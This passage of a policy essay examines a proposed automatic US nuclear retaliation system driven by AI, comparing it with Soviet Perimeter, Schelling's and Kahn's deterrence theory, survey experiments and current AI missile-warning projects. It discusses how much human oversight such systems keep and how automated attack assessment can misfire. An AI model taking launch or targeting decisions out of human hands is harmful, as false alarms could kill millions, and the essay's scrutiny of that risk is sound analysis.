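If the number of missiles has a weight of 0.6 and the other features 0.2 each, the Russian scenario scores 0.74 and the North Korean one 0.34. The lower score is the closer match, so the system strikes North Korea. If the targets have the 0.6 weight instead, the Russian scenario scores 0.42 and the North Korean one 0.66, and the system launches hundreds of warheads at Russia. The system has the same correct sensor readings in both cases. If the submarine was Chinese, both responses hit a country that had not attacked.

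The 2019 phrase about criteria "designed by programmers" suggests that someone other than the president might choose those weights, although the weights could matter as much as the responses he picked.

The rule about disagreement might catch this problem, but only by luck. The algorithms could all agree that six missiles are heading for Alaska and Colorado, because that is true. If several algorithms also did the matching, and their designers had given them different weights, they might disagree, and the system would refer the decision to a person. With the same weights, they would agree on a bad match. A safer design would have a cut-off, referring any attack too far from every stored scenario to a person. The published design has no cut-off, so it would always match an attack to the closest scenario, however poor the fit.

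Referral also requires someone to answer. Lowther and McGiffin don't say who that would be or what happens if nobody responds, which is quite likely if the attack has killed the leadership. If the system launched after a set time without an answer, it would be close to the timer design the Soviets apparently rejected. If it waited indefinitely, an attacker could escape automatic retaliation by making its attack unusual enough to be referred.

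*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes standing orders, code-named Furtherance, for commanders to follow if an attack killed the president or left him missing. Until October 1968, the orders called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended a change. "This was dangerous," his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him. The new orders allowed a limited response against the country responsible and called for a conventional response to a conventional attack. Human commanders would have carried out the old orders, and one of them might have balked at destroying a country that had done nothing, but an automatic system would carry out its preset response as written.

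### Cancelling, losing contact and changing presidents

Only the president can rescind a launch order (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). In automatic mode, he could presumably stop a launch by switching the system back to manual, if he acted in time. Lowther and McGiffin don't discuss whether anyone else could do this if he can't be reached. If more people could cancel a launch, a false alarm would be easier to stop, but an enemy would have more people to impersonate. After a launch, only bombers can be called back. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* (Office of the Historian), a set of emergency instructions from 1959, told the commander to alert his "manned retaliatory forces" that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

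The effect of a communications failure is also unclear. Unlike Perimeter, the American design does not list loss of contact with the leadership as a condition for launching, so automatic mode might respond in the same way whether the president was dead, cut off or undecided. If an ordinary fault cut the link between the president and the system during a crisis, he might be unable to switch it off.

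The 1959 orders were stricter. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had instructions for a case in which a nuclear attack "has in fact occurred" and its commander could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A warning of missiles in flight would not have met the first condition.

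Stored choices can also outlast the person who made them. Lowther and McGiffin place the planning session after the president's election, but they do not explain whether his predecessor's choices lapse, how he could revise his own later, or whether they would bind a vice-president who took over during an attack. Earlier American orders predelegating the use of nuclear weapons mostly stayed in force when the president changed. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces them from President Dwight Eisenhower, who approved them in late 1959. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, a White House aide, warned John F. Kennedy about the danger of "decisions-in-advance", but Kennedy let the orders stand, and they were still in force during the Cuban missile crisis. In March 1964 Johnson approved an updated version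 that he understood to be basically the same.

There was confusion even about who came next. At the briefing where Johnson considered the update, an aide said that if nobody could reach the president or a vice-president, the power passed to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence. There was no vice-president at the time, and Burr points out that the Speaker of the House was legally next in line. Johnson's staff passed the 1968 orders to the incoming Nixon administration, and the released documents don't show whether Nixon changed them.

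### Who makes the decision?

Lowther and McGiffin maintain that their system does not give AI decision-making authority. That is accurate for manual mode, in which the president can reject what the system shows him. It is harder to say of automatic mode. The president chooses in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, but the machine determines whether an attack is happening and which kind it is, and nobody has to check those findings before the launch.

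Supporters of an American dead hand could argue that authority is a legal matter, and that a president who approved the rule and switched the system on would be responsible for what followed, just as Eisenhower was responsible for the powers he gave his commanders. They could also argue that a president today has less freedom than it appears. Blair, who opposed automatic launch, wrote that the American nuclear posture already channels presidents towards pre-programmed plans. Supporters could add that a president who had time to consider his options in advance might well choose better than one who had six minutes to decide.

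But this argument only defends the way the president picks a response. The error in a false alarm comes earlier, when someone or something concludes that an attack is under way. In January 1963, McNamara told other officials that a commander acting under advance authority might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and so only the president should decide to launch in response to an "apparent" attack. (He still recommended the updated orders the next year.) McNamara treated judging whether the attack was real as part of the decision to launch, and in automatic mode the machine would make that judgement. Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* uses the term "pre-delegating" military force to machines, which describes such a system more accurately than saying it has no authority.

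A president might refuse to use such a system. Lowther and McGiffin admit that a president choosing nuclear responses in advance may seem implausible, but add that nobody can know until one is asked. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that launch authority is the power leaders would be least willing to hand to a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz also expect most leaders to hold back, given the risks of malfunction, hacking and programs whose workings nobody understands.

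The peacetime sessions could be useful even if the president's choices were never connected to a sensor. Lowther and McGiffin write that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president in a real attack would have to learn during it. In the sessions, he could practise with his advisers and have planners add the responses he prefers to the existing book of strike plans.

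## Would automatic retaliation make an attack less likely?

Lowther and McGiffin want automatic retaliation mainly to deter an attack. They fear that new weapons could kill the president or cut him off before he can respond, and that an enemy who believed this might attack. The enemy might also hope that a president who survived would hesitate. If a computer will retaliate in either case, the enemy can't avoid retaliation by killing the president quickly or by relying on him to hesitate.

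In an article in the journal *Survival*, summarised by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI, political scientist Nathan Orlando calls certainty the main advantage of a dead hand. He writes that retaliatory strikes would go ahead even if part of the command system stopped working. He still concludes that AI should not make launch decisions.

### A response that nobody can withhold

A threat of nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would also ruin the country that made it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a country can make such a threat believable by giving up its own freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an attacker who was counting on a retreat must reconsider. By the same logic, other countries would probably never attack a country that had no choice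 but to retaliate.

According to Schelling, the threat of automatic retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy understands what will follow and is in control of its own actions. An automatic system can't deter a launch by a rogue officer or an accidental launch, although it might well respond to either.

He also doubted that the United States could convince anyone it had committed itself so completely. The Soviets would expect the Americans to reconsider and find a way to give them, in his children's phrase, "one more chance". In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried to make a similar threat believable with words. He told the American statesman Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to keep its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically". A computer that could launch by itself would be better evidence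 than officials' statements, provided the other side believed that it existed.

However, Schelling thought that some threats need no such help. He drew a rough line at the national border. People readily believe that a country will fight for its own territory, but find it harder to believe that it will risk destruction for another country's. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had first calculated whether it was worth it.

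If Schelling was right, automation adds least to the threat that Lowther and McGiffin most want to strengthen, retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. An attacker would be risking its own survival if it counted on the president not to retaliate, even though he would gain nothing by destroying another country once his own was in ruins. Automation should make more difference to a threat that people would otherwise doubt, such as a threat to use nuclear weapons over a small neighbouring country.

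*Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Air Force Magazine, 2014) reprints a 1960 passage in which Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation. His device would cost perhaps $10 billion and could kill everyone on Earth. A computer would set it off if sensors detected, for example, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Coding errors aside, Kahn thought this was close to an ideal deterrent against a direct attack. He rejected it because a failure would kill too many people, and too automatically for anyone to intervene.

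The Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped to found, gives his list of six qualities that a deterrent should have: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. Automatic retaliation is frightening and inexorable, and it can be persuasive. It does badly on accident resistance and control because, if nobody can withhold the response to a real attack, nobody can stop it after a false alarm. Designers can add an override, but an enemy may then hope that the president will use it.

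The proposed American system is much milder than the doomsday machine, since it would fire ordinary nuclear forces and select among several responses. It is closer to what Kahn called a Homicide Pact Machine, which would automatically lead each side to destroy the other if deterrence failed. Kahn thought such a machine had many of the doomsday machine's drawbacks in a less extreme form.

### How much time is there to save?

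Lowther and McGiffin note that warning time has shrunk since the 1950s, when Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. They expect newer weapons to leave even less time than ballistic missiles do, but the weapons they list would affect warning in different ways.

The shortest flight time in the article is for hypersonic cruise missiles, which may take six minutes from launch to impact, according to Rich Moore, a RAND engineer quoted there. The article later treats six minutes as the most that a president may have to decide, but a six-minute flight would leave less time than that, because the missile would first have to be detected and reported to the president. At five times the speed of sound, the speed given in the article, a missile covers roughly 540 kilometres in six minutes. A ship or submarine off the Atlantic coast could hit Washington from that range, but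 not the missile fields in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. The weapon is therefore a far greater threat to the country's leaders than to its missiles.

Hypersonic glide vehicles travel much further. A large rocket launches them, and they glide at close to 20 times the speed of sound. Even at that speed, a flight of 9,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from the southern Urals to North Dakota, would take about 25 minutes, only slightly less than a ballistic missile needs. Glide vehicles affect warning mainly because they fly lower, so radar detects them later, and because their targets are harder to predict. Infrared satellites can still detect the rocket that launches them.

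Most cruise missiles in service are slower than sound and would need about an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres. The danger is that they could go unnoticed, because they fly low, follow roundabout routes and are hard for radar to pick up. Lowther and McGiffin worry that an enemy could use them to destroy crucial parts of the command system before the main attack. This is a serious worry, but a faster computer would not solve it, because their automatic mode starts from warning data and could not respond to a missile that no sensor had detected. A system like Perimeter, which is triggered by nuclear explosions, could respond, but only after the missile had hit its target.

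The argument about time is therefore strongest for a surprise attack on Washington from such close range that sensors detect it but the president has no time to respond. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, by contrast, said there would be time for full deliberation "in the most plausible scenarios". That doesn't rule out a surprise attack on Washington, and a government has reasons to sound confident about its own warning system. But Lowther and McGiffin would still have to show why such an attack would prevent the United States from retaliating later.

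### What the attack would have to destroy

If missiles hit Washington six minutes after launch, before the president has given an order, a larger attack arriving later could destroy the silos, the bombers on the ground and the fixed command centres, but not submarines it couldn't find. According to the Department of Defense, the United States can launch while an attack is under way but does not rely on doing so, because its forces are set up to withstand an initial attack. The United States also normally puts only one warhead on each land-based missile. An attacker must use at least one warhead to destroy each missile, so it gains less than if each missile carried several.

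An attacker who wanted to escape retaliation would also have to sink the submarines at sea or cut them off from everyone who could give them an order. American officials have long assumed that the ocean hides submarines well enough, but two former officials disagree about how long it will. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast transcript, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear weapons at the State Department, says that the United States can't bet on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years, because better sensors will collect more data and AI will find fainter signals in it. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, doesn't think this is close, but says that even a 10 per cent rise in the risk might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

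If McGuire is right, the case for launching promptly gets stronger, because the country could safely hold back fewer weapons. But an attacker would have to destroy nearly all the submarines at about the same time, which is harder than finding one. Automation would only help the country launch its silo missiles before losing them, because it would not make the submarines harder to find. It would also have to act on the warning alone.

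Retaliation also depends on orders, which might never be given if an attack kills the leaders. An automatic system offers some benefit here because it can act when no one with authority is left. McGuire thinks the United States hardly needs this. It has planned extensively for an attack on its leadership, he says, and taking people out of the decision would add substantial risk for little benefit. He thinks Russia is different because its leaders have less confidence that their forces would carry out an order. That would explain why Perimeter's rockets could bypass the missile crews, but not why the Soviets apparently kept duty officers at the step before.

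A computer helps much less if communications are the weak point. It needs data from satellites and radars, and its orders have to reach silos and submarines through whatever links survive the attack. Damage that cuts off a living president could easily cut off the computer too. Designers could give the computer its own links, as the Soviets did with Perimeter's rockets, but those links could just as well carry an order from a person. The United States would get much of the benefit by building the links without automating the decision.

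### Other ways to secure a response

Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that a country can protect its ability to retaliate either by preventing surprise or by building forces that survive it. He said better warning and better survival are partly substitutes and compete for the same money. But they lead to different choices in a crisis. A country that depends on warning must either launch, and perhaps start a war by mistake, or wait, and perhaps lose its weapons. A country whose weapons can survive an attack is free to wait. Its enemy then has less reason to fear a hasty launch and can be calmer too.

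Schelling argued that keeping armed bombers in the air might cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground, yet make accidental war less likely, because their commanders would not have to hurry. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." In the American automatic mode, a false alarm could trigger a launch without anyone deciding to launch, so an accident could cause a war directly.

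Automatic launch has several rivals, which differ in what they do when the leaders are dead and when the warning is false:

| Arrangement | If the leaders are dead | If the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-out, with survivable forces and links | A successor decides, if the military can reach one | No warheads land, so nobody has a reason to launch |
| Delayed order that needs confirmation | Someone else must confirm it | The order lapses |
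| Delayed order that stands unless cancelled | Retaliation follows | Launch follows if the cancellation fails |
| Delegated authority | A commander decides | The commander may believe the warning too |
| Letters of last resort | Submarine captains follow their letters | The letters stay sealed while captains are in contact with home |
| Automatic launch on warning | Retaliation follows | Launch follows unless the algorithms disagree or the president stops it |
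| Automatic launch after explosions | Retaliation follows | No launch unless the explosion sensors also fail |

Lowther and McGiffin accept that a much stronger second-strike force could deter an attack by itself. They object that the United States would have to accept many American deaths in the first strike, and perhaps the loss of its leaders and part of its arsenal. The deaths are a weak objection, because automatic retaliation doesn't stop missiles already in flight, so the same people would die. Cost is a better objection, because a plan to modernise American nuclear forces was already going to cost $494 billion over ten years, and they think a stronger second-strike force would require radical changes to it. But they give no price for their AI system, so readers can't compare the cost of the two options.

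They call their next alternative, a pre-emptive strike, antithetical to American values but think it may be more acceptable than the destruction of American society. It would depend entirely on judging an enemy's intentions, which the KGB's Operation RYAN did badly. It would also make every crisis more dangerous. Schelling pointed out that a frightened government may attack to guard against a worse war that it expects the other side to start. If the United States announced a policy of striking first, its enemies would have good reason to expect an attack.

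The remaining alternative is to station missiles close to Russia or China to push them into negotiations. Lowther and McGiffin say similar pressure produced the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. They concede that if one country, such as China, refused, the result could be an arms race instead. Stationing missiles nearby could also encourage the other side to automate its retaliation, since the planned Pershing II missiles in Europe added to the fear of decapitation that led the Soviets to build Perimeter.

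A president who receives a warning could also choose a response immediately but delay carrying it out. The launch message already includes a time, so this wouldn't require a new kind of order. The main difficulty is that he might die in the meantime. If the order needs a second person to confirm that warheads have landed, a false alarm wouldn't cause a launch, but retaliation would depend on that person surviving. If the order stands unless he cancels it, retaliation is more certain, but the order has the same defect as the timer that the Soviets apparently rejected.

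*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that American presidents as late as Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. A commander who has lost contact with Washington can look for other evidence, including whether any explosions have occurred, and can decide that the prepared response makes no sense. But delegation also allows more people to start a nuclear war, and one of them may do so without good reason.

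Britain's letters of last resort avoid much of the risk of retaliating by mistake, because a submarine captain has no reason to open one until he concludes that his government is gone. A false warning that lasts 20 minutes would not lead him to do so. Each new prime minister also writes new letters, so the instructions don't outlast the person who gave them. Retaliation is less certain than with a machine, because a prime minister might have told the captain not to retaliate. But the letters are secret, so an enemy that attacked would still be risking its own destruction. The arrangement suits submarines because they can wait, but it would not save missiles in silos.

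### When the extra accidents outweigh the deterrence

A simple inequality sets the benefit of automation against its main cost. Let A be the yearly chance of a nuclear attack without automation, B the yearly chance with it, and C the yearly chance of an accidental launch that automation adds. If an attack and an accidental launch would do equal harm, automation helps only if

A − B > C

Suppose that automation cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 0.10 to 0.08 per cent but adds a 0.05 per cent yearly chance of an accidental launch. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. The total yearly risk then rises from 0.10 to 0.13 per cent. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from about 4.9 to about 6.3 per cent, even though the system makes an attack less likely, as its supporters say.

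With that amount of deterrence, the system would do more good than harm only if it caused fewer than one accidental launch in 5,000 years. Even if it deterred every attack, the limit would be one accidental launch in 1,000 years. The benefit can never be larger than the existing risk of attack, so people who think nuclear deterrence works well today have the least to gain from automating it.

Assuming that an accidental launch would do as much harm as an attack is a simplification, because a stored response might be small and the other side might recognise the mistake and hold back. With these numbers, automation would leave the expected harm unchanged if an accidental launch did 40 per cent as much harm as an attack. But a country that sees missiles coming has no easy way to know that a computer launched them by mistake, so it may be unwise to count on a smaller war.

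The risks of attack and accident also affect each other. If Russian leaders thought an American machine might launch by mistake during a crisis, waiting would look more dangerous, and they might strike first. In that case B could be higher than A. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists worries in the literature besides accidents, including machine miscalculation, the loss of human "firebreaks" against escalation and the speed of AI-enabled warfare.

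The inequality can also favour automation. If Perimeter kept leaders from launching on warning, as its builders intended, it may have made an accidental launch less likely, in which case C would be negative. This argument does not apply to the American automatic mode, which would itself launch on warning.

Other remedies must pass the same test, but some can pass it more easily. If better links to submarines cut the yearly chance of attack only from 0.10 to 0.09 per cent, half the machine's reduction in the example, but caused no accidental launches, the country would still be safer.

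### An automated threat over Estonia

No experiment can measure how often automatic retaliation would deter a real attack. The closest evidence comes from *Delegating Destruction*, in which Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked people in Britain how they would respond to a nuclear threat and tested whether their responses changed if a computer would carry out the threat.

The story is set in 2030, when Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin warns that if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, he announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect such an attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm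 that he has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the threat. They also said whether Britain should join in using missiles or aircraft despite the threat, and how likely Russia was to launch by mistake even if NATO held back. In the first sample, 800 members of the public each read one of the two explicit threats. A second public sample read a version that did not state outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers then gave 117 members of Parliament both threats in this softer wording, in random order.

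| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for military action despite it | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Belief that Russia might launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

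In their magazine article, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automation made the public over 13 points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. The journal paper reports a 12.3-point increase in this belief in the first sample, and an increase of over 13 points in the fear of a mistaken launch. The magazine figure may come from the second sample, since the article mentions over 1,000 citizens.

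The result for MPs is odd because automation made them less willing to defend Estonia by force without making them think a nuclear launch was more likely. According to *Out of the Loop*, they put the chance at 38.5 per cent on average when Putin would decide and 39.1 per cent when a computer would. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer, partly because nobody can bargain with it, and so may have preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have felt that an unprecedented automatic threat would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also included only 117 MPs, so a nine-point effect is a net change of about ten people.

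Much of the intimidation came from explicitly mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants first read a warning in which Putin told NATO not to attack but did not explicitly threaten to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz found that 35 per cent of the first public sample then thought a nuclear launch more likely than not if NATO went ahead. That rose to 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not. MPs' average estimate of the chance of a launch was 34.3 per cent after the first warning, so nearly all of the later increase came from making the threat explicit and hardly any from automating it.

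These results give some support to Schelling's theory in the kind of case where he thought threats were hardest to believe, since Russia was threatening nuclear war in the scenario to keep land it had just seized from another country. But the experiment did not ask participants to consider a nuclear attack on a country with a dead hand, so it provides little evidence that an American dead hand would deter Russia. It also assured participants that the system was real and running, which avoided the large practical difficulty of convincing an adversary.

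### Bluffing, secrecy and coercion

In a real crisis, a government would have to convince its enemy that its retaliation would be automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz think verification would be extremely difficult, since no state is likely to share its launch software and risk revealing a weakness. If automated threats work, states will also be tempted to bluff, because pretending to have an automatic system carries no risk that it will launch by accident. That temptation makes honest claims harder to believe. A president who followed Lowther and McGiffin's plan and announced that he had switched to automatic mode would face this problem, because nobody outside the government could see whether he had.

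A state that claims it would retaliate automatically could make the claim more convincing by testing the system in view of others or announcing it publicly. A public announcement would put its leader's reputation at stake, because a leader caught bluffing would find it harder to make the same threat again. Schwartz and Horowitz expect people to believe the claim more readily if the country is losing a war, or if its ruler is an autocrat who distrusts the army. Spies and intercepted messages might provide independent evidence of whether the claim is true.

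Automatic retaliation may deter an enemy who isn't sure the system is on. Schwartz and Horowitz think a reasonable chance that it is on could be enough to make a government consider backing down. Orlando similarly argues, in an article that RTVI summarises, that attackers who merely suspect retaliation is automatic will be less likely to attack. This weakens the case for building the system, because if suspicion provides most of the deterrence, a country can get much of the benefit by refusing to say what it has, without adding any risk of an automatic launch.

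An automatic retaliation system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists, and the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. Lowther and McGiffin write that after the United States learned about Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. If so, learning about the system did change American plans. But James Woolsey's astonishment suggests that few people knew about it. A state that wants to deter attacks also can't reveal too much. An enemy who knew exactly which sensor readings would trigger a launch could plan an attack that avoided them, or fake them to draw the state into a war with another country.

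Most of this debate assumes that the country with the machine is defending itself. The Estonian scenario is troubling because the country uses the machine to protect an invasion. Perimeter's conditions included nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, whereas the computer in the experiment would launch in response to conventional missiles or aircraft used to defend an ally. A false alarm would also be easier to trigger, since any flight near Estonia might look like the start of a NATO operation.

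Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that NATO use war games to work out its response to such a threat before it faces one. They also want nuclear-armed states to strengthen their second-strike forces, so that they have less reason to automate retaliation out of fear of decapitation. That should make automation less appealing as a defense, but it would do less to dissuade a government that wants it for coercion.

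Kahn also considered using a doomsday machine for coercion. His Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine would monitor world affairs and destroy the Earth if the Soviets broke any rule on a list the Americans had published. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own list. The two lists would almost certainly conflict, since the first rule on each would probably forbid the other side's machine. A modern system could have the same flaw without threatening the whole planet. If Russia automated a nuclear response to any NATO strike in Estonia, and NATO automated one to any Russian advance there, ordinary fighting could set off both systems before either side's leaders had a chance to back down.

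## What machine help short of automatic launch is planned or being built?

The projects that American officials have described publicly stop well short of automatic retaliation. Software would sort sensor data, speed up planning or help messages get through, and the president would still give any order to launch. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

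The largest relevant projects are in missile warning and missile defence. Officials rarely present them as nuclear command projects, but they produce or process the kind of data that goes into an attack assessment. In late 2026 the main ideas were at very different stages:

| Step | Machine help | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Before a launch | Predicting launches from intelligence and other data | A company reportedly does this for a government client; no known link to NC3 |
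| Detection | Filtering out false missile tracks | Developed and due in service in 2025; no public confirmation |
| Detection | Central processing of satellite data | In service at one squadron; due at the main warning squadron by early 2027 |
| Assessment | Matching satellite data with radar data | Planned |
| Assessment | AI that combines sensor data and intelligence into scored alerts | Requested from companies |
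| Options | Faster military planning | In use for logistics; an ambition for strike options |
| Recommendation | Simulating an enemy's reactions for leaders | Suggested |
| Transmission | Choosing the safest route for an order | Suggested |
| Transmission | Defending networks against hackers | Work under way |

### Filtering false missile tracks

When a satellite detects a moving heat source, software joins the detections into a track. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force staff followed more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real one. Operators have to examine and dismiss these false alarms, which seldom reach a president. The figures imply only five or six real events a month, which is hard to reconcile with the six to 20 missiles per shift that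 Hayes cites, so the two sources are probably counting different things.

A team at Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, proposed reducing this workload with a trained classifier that uses dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. In a study of more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event. At the ratio above, operators would still see about 240 false tracks for each real one.

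The program missed no real missiles, which is the more important result. How much this proves depends on how many of the tracks were real, and Sodders doesn't report that number. If the study had the same proportion of real tracks as the live system, only about 80 were real. A filter that wrongly rejected one real missile in 50 would still have nearly a one in five chance of missing none of those 80.

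It also matters whether operators can see the tracks the software rejects. Sodders describes a filter that reduces the number of false events operators see. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing the software, told C4ISRNET that the system would flag a doubtful track and still show it to the operator, who would decide. That would let the operator correct a wrong rejection. If the filter hid a real missile's track, nobody could correct the error until another sensor detected the missile, and for an intercontinental missile that could be a radar about ten minutes after launch.

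Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the software would be installed in the ground stations of the main infrared satellites and begin operating in 2025. Public sources don't confirm that either happened.

### New satellites and new ground software

The Space Force is also replacing the software that processes satellite warnings, through a programme called FORGE. Older systems often kept data from different sensors apart, and FORGE is meant to process all of it centrally. Space Operations Command announced that a squadron in Colorado had accepted the new data-processing software on 23 September 2025. The squadron mainly provides intelligence on regional launches, but Sodders reports in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that FORGE should be supporting it with the round-the-clock national warning mission by early 2027. In April 2025 Space Systems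 Command awarded SciTec a $259 million contract for the next part of the system.

Officials also want FORGE to receive data from the early-warning radars, so that operators can match an infrared detection with a radar track. Neither account of FORGE mentions AI, and the matching may well follow fixed rules. But if one program processed both the infrared and radar data, dual phenomenology would not protect against a fault in that program, which is the weakness the 1979 false warning exposed.

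Another layer is going into low orbit. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, describes a planned network of at least 300 to 500 satellites. They are meant to track hypersonic weapons that the present satellites may lose. GAO sets out how a warning would travel:

1. A processor on board the satellite searches the infrared images for possible missiles. It turns each one into a two-dimensional track, with a position, a direction of movement and a brightness.
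2. The satellite sends the track to the ground, either directly or through other satellites, mostly by laser.
3. Ground software forwards the track to users, who include military and intelligence leaders. It also combines tracks from satellites with different viewing angles into a three-dimensional one.

All of this has to happen in near real time, so processors in orbit would first identify a possible missile, and a leader on the ground would receive a finished track. GAO does not specify whether the processors use machine learning, but a fixed-rule program doing the same job would influence what people see just as much.

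The network is also late and less mature than its builders have reported. GAO found that the Space Development Agency, which runs the project, had overestimated the readiness of some technology and cut back its early demonstrations. The military commands that would use the data complained that they knew too little about how the agency set its requirements. The contractor Raytheon asked to end its contract for seven satellites after underestimating the software, including what a satellite must do by itself when it loses its network connection. The agency doesn't plan to start launching the satellites that would complete the system until 2029. Space Systems Command's *USSF’s Resilient Missile Warning Program Achieves Critical Design Milestone* reports design progress on separate warning satellites in medium orbit.

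### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

The most ambitious public request for AI in this area came in September 2026 from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. DIU asked companies to submit proposals by 24 September for its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, software that would turn scattered data into a constantly updated picture of missile and space threats. The software would take in live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, geographic data and classified intelligence reports. It would look for patterns that human analysts would miss, predict how threats will behave, and identify which attacker or weapon was responsible for an event.

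DIU wants the result on screen, or available to query, within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The software should normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute and cope with bursts of about five gigabytes. The three-second difference would mean almost nothing to a president with ten minutes to decide, but it matters more to missile defence, because a warhead moving at seven kilometres a second travels 21 kilometres in that time.

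The software would show its results to people on visual displays and send them to other programs over fast data links to "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". Each alert would carry a confidence score. DIU wants the alerts to work with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or an automated process. It does not list which actions might be automatic. They could include pointing another sensor at the same patch of sky, which would do little harm if the alert was false, or helping to aim an interceptor.

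The request contains nothing about launching nuclear weapons, and Military Times covered it as a missile defence project, but the work overlaps with attack assessment. If the output reached the officers who make that assessment, they would have to know what the score was based on. For example, intelligence reports might predict a Russian attack, and a satellite might then pick up an ambiguous heat source. Software that combines the two might reasonably give the alert a high score, but the score would partly reflect what analysts already expected. An officer who mistook it for a pure sensor reading would count the analysts' suspicion twice.

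DIU wants the software to show its reasoning and record where its data came from. This could help an officer check whether the satellite and the radar had each detected something, though there might not be time. Companies also have to demonstrate their software on an unclassified system, which will reveal little about how it handles secret intelligence. A successful prototype could lead to a production contract without further competition.

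### How Golden Dome could feed the same chain

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would bring in more machine-processed data. Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* describes one part, a fleet of interceptors in low orbit. According to the command, designers must integrate AI with the tracking satellites and interceptors to deal with fast, manoeuvring missiles. By early 2026 the command had signed 20 agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with twelve companies. It wants to demonstrate a first capability in 2028. The interceptors are meant to be able to hit a missile while its rocket is still burning, and because that takes a few minutes at most, there is strong pressure to automate.

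A few weeks before he took command of STRATCOM in December 2025, Admiral Richard Correll described a connection between Golden Dome and nuclear warning. In written answers published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he wrote that STRATCOM and Space Command were working together on Golden Dome's critical requirements, including the integrated system for threat warning and attack assessment. He also supported adding "non-traditional" sensors to that system to make warnings more accurate. Space Command now runs the sensors, the warning centre and the computers that fuse their data, but STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the whole system, including the data those computers process.

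Correll did not describe how data would pass from Golden Dome to the officers who advise the president, so any account of that step is inference. A problem could arise because false alarms are more acceptable in missile defence than in nuclear warning. Firing an interceptor at a false track wastes money, but a missed warhead could destroy a city, so designers have good reason to set the alarm threshold low. Commanders have set it high for warning of an attack on North America. If alerts tuned for missile defence entered the president's conference without a label, officers might give them more weight than they deserve.

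### Predicting launches

Some tools are meant to warn of a launch before it happens. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical 2026 article in The New Republic, connects them with "left of launch", the Pentagon's term for stopping a missile while it is still on the ground. The methods include hacking, sabotage and air strikes. The term comes from their position before the launch on a left-to-right timeline.

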